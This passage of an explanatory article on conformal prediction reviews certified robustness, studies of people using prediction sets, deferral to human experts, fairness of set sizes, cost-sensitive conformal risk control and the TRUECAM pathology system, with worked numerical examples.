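*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a similar comparison for ordinary single-label classifiers on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.14, the network's answer was correct and provably unchangeable for 56.1% of images with smoothing, compared with 35.0% with a verification method on a different network. Smoothing took 2,000 runs of the network per image and verification took one. The paper's new method reduces smoothing to 51 runs, but it certifies fewer images and allows up to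 5% of images, on average, to receive a false certificate.

The question remains open for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet because Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RCP1 on neither dataset, and Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp only with older smoothing methods. Smoothing has few competitors so far at larger radii. BinCP's CIFAR-10 sets average about 4.4 labels at a radius of 0.5, with 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, while Massena and colleagues leave robust sets at such radii to future work.

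The choice between smoothing and bounds on the network depends on more than set size. Bounds require the network's weights, while smoothing also works when the user can only send images to someone else's classifier and read the scores. However, bounds use no random noise that an attacker could predict and exploit.

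## How people and systems act on prediction sets

A prediction set such as {cat, dog} contains two possible labels, but most systems have to choose one label or one action. There are three common ways to do this.

| Use | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accept singletons and send other images to a person | Singletons are rarely wrong, and the person does better than the network on the rest | The images that confuse the network also confuse the person |
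| Show the set to a person, who picks a label | The person can tell which label is right, and notices when none is | The person picks a wrong label from the set |
| Choose an action that is acceptable for every label in the set | Such an action exists, and the set contains the correct label | The set misses the correct label, and the action is harmful |

### Sending uncertain images to a person

Suppose a predictor returns singletons for 8,000 of 10,000 images, and 2.5% of them are wrong. The system accepts these labels, and a person classifies the other 2,000 images. If the person gets 90% of them right, 9,600 images end up with the correct label. If the person gets only 60% right, the total is 9,000. If the network's top label is correct for 70% of the same 2,000 images, using it everywhere would give 9,200 correct labels, so involving the weaker person makes the system worse. (The user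 has to measure the 2.5% separately, because the coverage guarantee doesn't limit singleton errors to α.)

People may not be a reliable check on a classifier's predictions on CIFAR-100. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller asked 20 people to classify 15 random CIFAR-100 images each, and the participants got 69% right on average (*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, 2022). The study's own network was about 65% accurate, but the DINOv3 classifier reaches 96.0%. People would probably do better with full-size photographs, so the comparison may not apply to deployed cameras.

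Babbar and colleagues also developed a method, D-CP, in which the network learns which images to pass on:

1. Give the network an extra output that means "defer", and reward it for using this output on training images that the person classifies correctly.
2. Remove the images that the network defers from the calibration set.
3. Compute the threshold from the remaining images, and build prediction sets only for new images that the network keeps.

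The coverage guarantee then applies to the images the network keeps, because calibration images and new images pass through the same filter.

In a test of D-CP on CIFAR-100 with a simulated person who was right 70% of the time, deferring 20% of the images raised the accuracy of the whole system from 65.2% to 72.3%. With RAPS and a 90% target, the average set shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36, partly because the average no longer included the deferred images. With five simulated people voting, accuracy rose to 79.0%. This implies that the group was right on nearly every deferred image, which is unlikely with real people because they tend to make mistakes on the same images.

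### Showing people the set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three tasks, which were to sort objects in awkward photographs shown for 0.22 seconds into 20 categories, match online comments to ten emotions, or sort names in sentences into 20 categories. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the network's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a RAPS prediction set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage. Participants could choose any label and learned the correct answer after each choice.

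The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Average set size | Effect of sets compared with no help | Effect of sets compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
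| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets made people more accurate on all three tasks, but not consistently faster. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Shorter lists may explain part of this gain. In a follow-up with less carefully tuned sets, which averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy was 56.9%.

On the emotion and name tasks, the network's top label alone was more accurate than people who had its prediction sets. People were more accurate than the network only on the photographs, and they were so even without the sets.

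Participants chose a label from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage suggested. On the emotion task, for example, the stated coverage was 92%, and participants chose from the set 92% of the time. This doesn't mean they chose a label outside the set when the correct one was missing from it.

The trial had no group that saw only the top label, which is the simplest alternative to a set. Babbar and colleagues had compared the two on CIFAR-100 with two groups of 15 people. Everyone labelled the same 18 images, using either the top label or a RAPS set with a 90% coverage target. Both groups were right 76% of the time, even though the researchers had included six images for which the top label was wrong and the set contained the correct one. People who saw sets rated their trust in the network at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 in the other group. The researchers conclude in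 their abstract that sets improve team performance over the top label, but their accuracy figures don't support this. Groups of 15 are also too small to rule out a real difference.

Greater trust in prediction sets is dangerous when a set omits the correct label. In a second study by Babbar and colleagues, 60 people labelled 15 CIFAR-100 images with either standard sets or D-CP. The standard sets omitted the correct label for three images, and people shown those sets chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time. D-CP gave no suggestions for those three images and shorter sets for the rest. Overall accuracy was 76% with D-CP and 67% with standard sets.

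The choice of images favoured D-CP, because the standard sets missed the label for a fifth of them, twice the rate a 90% target allows. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picking images breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Deferral was not a full remedy, since the reported averages imply that people in the D-CP group got only about a quarter to a third of the three deferred images right.

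In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, with 599 people and 1,000 possible ImageNet labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the top label, the ten most probable labels, or a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target. Only the top-label and top-ten displays included probabilities. Each person labelled four unaltered images and 12 with severe corruption, such as blur, snow or frost. Half the images were easy for the network and half were hard.

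Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The differences were larger for particular kinds of image:

| Images | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
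| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For easy images, the network's top label was already right, and a longer list gave people more chances to choose wrongly. Sets worked best on hard images. But when the sets averaged 91 labels, people who saw no predictions did just as well, with an accuracy of 52.2%.

The results for corrupted images also depend on unusually high coverage. The sets in the study contained the correct label for 90% of the hard corrupted images, and Zhang and colleagues saw about 80% in other selections. But in Kasa and Taylor's experiment, motion blur reduced a ResNet-50's RAPS coverage to 54%. People who tend to choose from the set could do much worse under those conditions.

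*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined. Someone shown the set {cat, dog} with 90% coverage doesn't know which label is more likely or how much weight to give their own impression of the image.

### Limiting people to the set

A designer can also prevent people from choosing a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about distorted images in 16 classes. The strict version required people to choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and name a different label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive error rate.

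People alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the network. This gap probably helped the strict version, because people's own ideas were often worse than the network's suggestions. An expert more accurate than the network might lose more from the restriction.

The error rate α also has to suit the people who use the sets. A low α makes the sets large, and a high α excludes too many correct labels. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find a good value by trying different error rates on a stream of images. They assume that someone who picks the correct label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it, and that someone who fails would also have failed with any larger set. One answer therefore shows what would have happened at many other error rates, which greatly reduces the number of trials.

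Nobody can verify this assumption for an individual choice, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. On average, though, people in the study were more accurate with smaller sets, unless the images were very easy.

In the strict version, a person always errs when the set excludes the correct label. Suppose someone correctly classifies 760 of 1,000 images alone and 850 with strict sets. If the sets exclude the correct label for 30 of the original 760, the system causes 30 errors that the person wouldn't have made alone, even though overall accuracy rises by nine percentage points. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Under a similar assumption, they estimate its frequency from people's unaided answers and keep it below a chosen limit. Using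 data from two human studies, they found a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising accuracy.

Strict sets also prevent a person from flagging images of unknown classes. If the network returns {automobile} for a bicycle, an operator who recognises the bicycle has no way to say so.

Sets designed for people don't have to be conformal. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) builds sets with a greedy algorithm, and a simulated expert was more accurate with them than with LAC, APS, RAPS or SAPS sets. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) selects several experts for each image and takes their majority vote. Its CIFAR-10H experiment simulates these experts from real people's mistakes. Neither simulation can show whether people would trust a misleading set, as they did in Babbar and colleagues' study.

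### Equal coverage or equal set size

Prediction sets can improve people's average accuracy while making them worse at recognising some classes. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, this tended to happen with bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, all of which the network recognised poorly.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomised trials on three tasks to study how the effect of prediction sets on people's accuracy differs between groups of examples. For each group, they compared the accuracy of people given sets with that of people given no help. Disparate impact is the largest difference between any two groups in how much sets change accuracy. If sets raise accuracy by 12 points for daytime images and 4 points for night images, the disparate impact is 8 points.

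Participants saw standard conformal sets, conformal sets with a separate threshold for each group, or sets with a chosen average size. Standard sets helped some groups more than others. Using separate thresholds, which equalises coverage across groups, increased these differences.

This is probably because people benefit most from short lists. Suppose standard sets average two labels for both day and night images but cover 92% of day images and 72% of night images. Raising night coverage to 90% might require five labels per set, while the day sets can become slightly shorter. People then get more help with the day images, which were already easier for the network.

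Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set size across groups. This contradicts a widely held view in conformal prediction that equal coverage is fair; Ding and colleagues, for example, describe sets with equal coverage across classes as effectively fair. The recommendation rests on a strong correlation between equal set sizes and lower disparate impact. None of the three tested methods fixes the set size for each group, so the effect of equalising it was not tested directly.

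Equal set size also has a drawback, since it would leave the night images in the example with a miss rate of 28%. Someone who can choose any label may correct some of these misses, but a person or machine limited to the set can't. When decisions have to stay within the set, unequal coverage leads directly to unequal error rates, so the argument for equal set size is strongest when people can choose a label outside it.

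### Choosing an action that suits every label

Some decisions don't require a single label. A driver-assistance system that receives {automobile, truck} can keep its distance from the vehicle in either case. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) develops this idea into a rule for choosing the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows.

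Suppose the set is {bird}, coverage is 90%, and the losses are 1 for a needless stop, 100 for failing to stop for a deer and 0 for driving on when the animal is a bird. In the worst case, the animal is a deer every time the set misses the true label, so driving on has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Stopping has a loss of at most 1, so the system stops even though "bird" is the only label in the set. Driving on becomes the better choice only when coverage exceeds 99%.

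This calculation assumes 90% coverage for this particular kind of image, which standard conformal prediction does not guarantee. If {bird} is wrong more often than the average set, the true risk is higher. Large sets cause a different problem, because a set with eight of the ten CIFAR-10 labels will usually include a label the system should stop for, so a cautious system would hardly move.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 showing that prediction sets are well suited to risk-averse decisions. It also notes that conformal methods have had less practical impact than their technical progress would suggest, arguably because users care about the consequences of errors, not the sets themselves.

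### When one miss costs ten times as much

Standard coverage treats all misses alike. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2022, limits an average loss instead of the miss rate. The user chooses a loss that never increases when a set gains labels and never exceeds some maximum B. The method then uses the smallest sets for which

(total loss on the calibration images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

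The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its expected loss is no higher than the limit. When each miss has a loss of 1, the method gives the standard conformal threshold. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1, that threshold is the 901st smallest score, which allows 99 misses.

Suppose that missing "deer" carries a loss of 10 and missing any other label carries a loss of 1. The calibration set has 1,000 images, including 100 deer, and the average loss must not exceed 0.1 per image. Since B, the maximum loss per image, is 10, the total loss on the calibration images can be at most 90. The table uses invented counts to compare three ways of building the sets.

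| Method | Missed deer | Other misses | Total cost | Share of images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 90% threshold | 12 | 87 | 207 | 90.1% |
| Higher threshold for every label | 4 | 50 | 90 | 94.6% |
| Easier entry for deer | 2 | 70 | 90 | 92.8% |

The standard threshold exceeds the cost limit by a wide margin. Raising it for every label solves the problem but adds many labels that have nothing to do with deer. A more targeted method admits a label if

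cost of missing the label × probability of the label ≥ t,

and uses conformal risk control to choose t. With t = 0.2, "deer" needs a probability of only 2%, while every other label needs 20%. If the network gives an image 70% for horse, 25% for dog, 4% for deer and 1% for cat, the set is {horse, dog, deer}. A uniform cut-off of 20% would leave out "deer".

As with LAC, this rule meets the limit with the fewest labels if the probabilities are correct, and the guarantee holds even if they aren't.

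A higher maximum loss requires more calibration images. With fewer than 99 images, the B term alone pushes the average above 0.1, so the system must return every label. An ordinary 90% coverage target needs only nine images.

A limit on average loss can still leave rare labels unprotected. If deer make up 1% of images and each missed deer has a loss of 10, a system that misses every deer but makes no other mistakes has an average loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is within the limit. A separate coverage guarantee for deer would prevent this.

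Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, use costs differently. They keep the standard coverage guarantee and try to find the least costly sets that satisfy it. Their costs apply to including a label, for example because a doctor would then have to order an uncomfortable test. If each label has its own cost, one of their methods admits labels for which

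probability of the label / cost of including the label

is above a threshold.

In this formula, a cost of 10 for "deer" would make the label ten times harder to include. A user who mistakenly entered the cost of missing a deer, instead of the cost of including the label, would get sets that miss more deer.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues also consider penalties that depend on the combination of labels in a set, such as the number of disease categories it covers. One method adds the penalty to the APS score, tunes its strength on separate images and then calibrates again with fresh ones. Another adds labels one at a time, favouring those with a high probability and a low penalty for the resulting set.

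With a 90% coverage target, these methods reduced costs on CIFAR-100, ImageNet, a wildlife photograph dataset and a skin image dataset, in some cases by 60% to 75%. The CIFAR-100 experiment only tests the optimisation, because the researchers assigned label costs at random and derived the categories from the network's features.

In a more realistic example with skin images, a standard prediction set for a picture of squamous cell carcinoma contained nine diagnoses, some of them benign. The utility-directed set contained five, all malignant, so a doctor would know to investigate cancer. But the same grouping can make a miss more harmful. If a set for a malignant lesion contains only benign conditions, it gives the doctor no reason to order a biopsy, and the coverage guarantee allows such a miss.

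More coherent sets can be longer. In a test with 49 skin conditions, the greedy method for limiting disease categories produced 677 sets with ten or more labels, while standard conformal prediction produced 588.

### TRUECAM and deferral in pathology

TRUECAM applies conformal prediction and deferral to cancer diagnosis. Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University developed it because, according to PolyU (2026), many pathology models lack a complete and verifiable way to ensure reliable diagnoses. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study, a collaboration with Vanderbilt Health and the University of Hong Kong, on 23 June 2026.

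TRUECAM works with an existing classifier, mainly to identify the subtype of non-small cell lung cancer from whole-slide images, which are high-resolution scans of tissue samples. According to CLP Magazine, it detects inputs outside the classifier's scope, removes ambiguous regions of the image and uses conformal prediction to control the error rate. It refers a case to a pathologist if the uncertainty is high or the input is out of scope. The scope check is important because conformal prediction alone can't recognise an unknown class.

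VUMC News reports that the researchers tested TRUECAM with a widely used classifier and four larger pathology models. The slides came from two cancer research consortia and from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, and the team assembled a separate collection of out-of-scope images. LabMedica reports that other tests covered breast, brain and kidney cancer, and a task with 46 classes.

In these tests, TRUECAM met error targets set in advance, reliably detected out-of-scope images and improved fairness across sex and race. The VUMC announcement does not give the numerical targets or the share of slides that TRUECAM left to pathologists. Without that share, it is hard to judge how useful the system is, because it could achieve a low error rate by answering only the easiest cases.

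At a given coverage, the error rate among accepted slides also depends on the share of slides deferred. With two subtypes and no empty sets, every miss is a wrong singleton. If a system has 95% coverage but returns singletons for only 20% of slides, 25% of those singletons are wrong. A 5% error target for accepted slides is therefore much stricter than a 95% coverage target.

These computational experiments measured the models' performance, not whether pathologists made better decisions with TRUECAM. Bradley Malin, one of the study's corresponding authors, points out that differences in how hospitals collect and stain tissue can also make a model confidently wrong. The slides from Queen Mary Hospital provide some evidence on this problem, but another hospital would still need to check the error rate on a labelled sample of its own slides.
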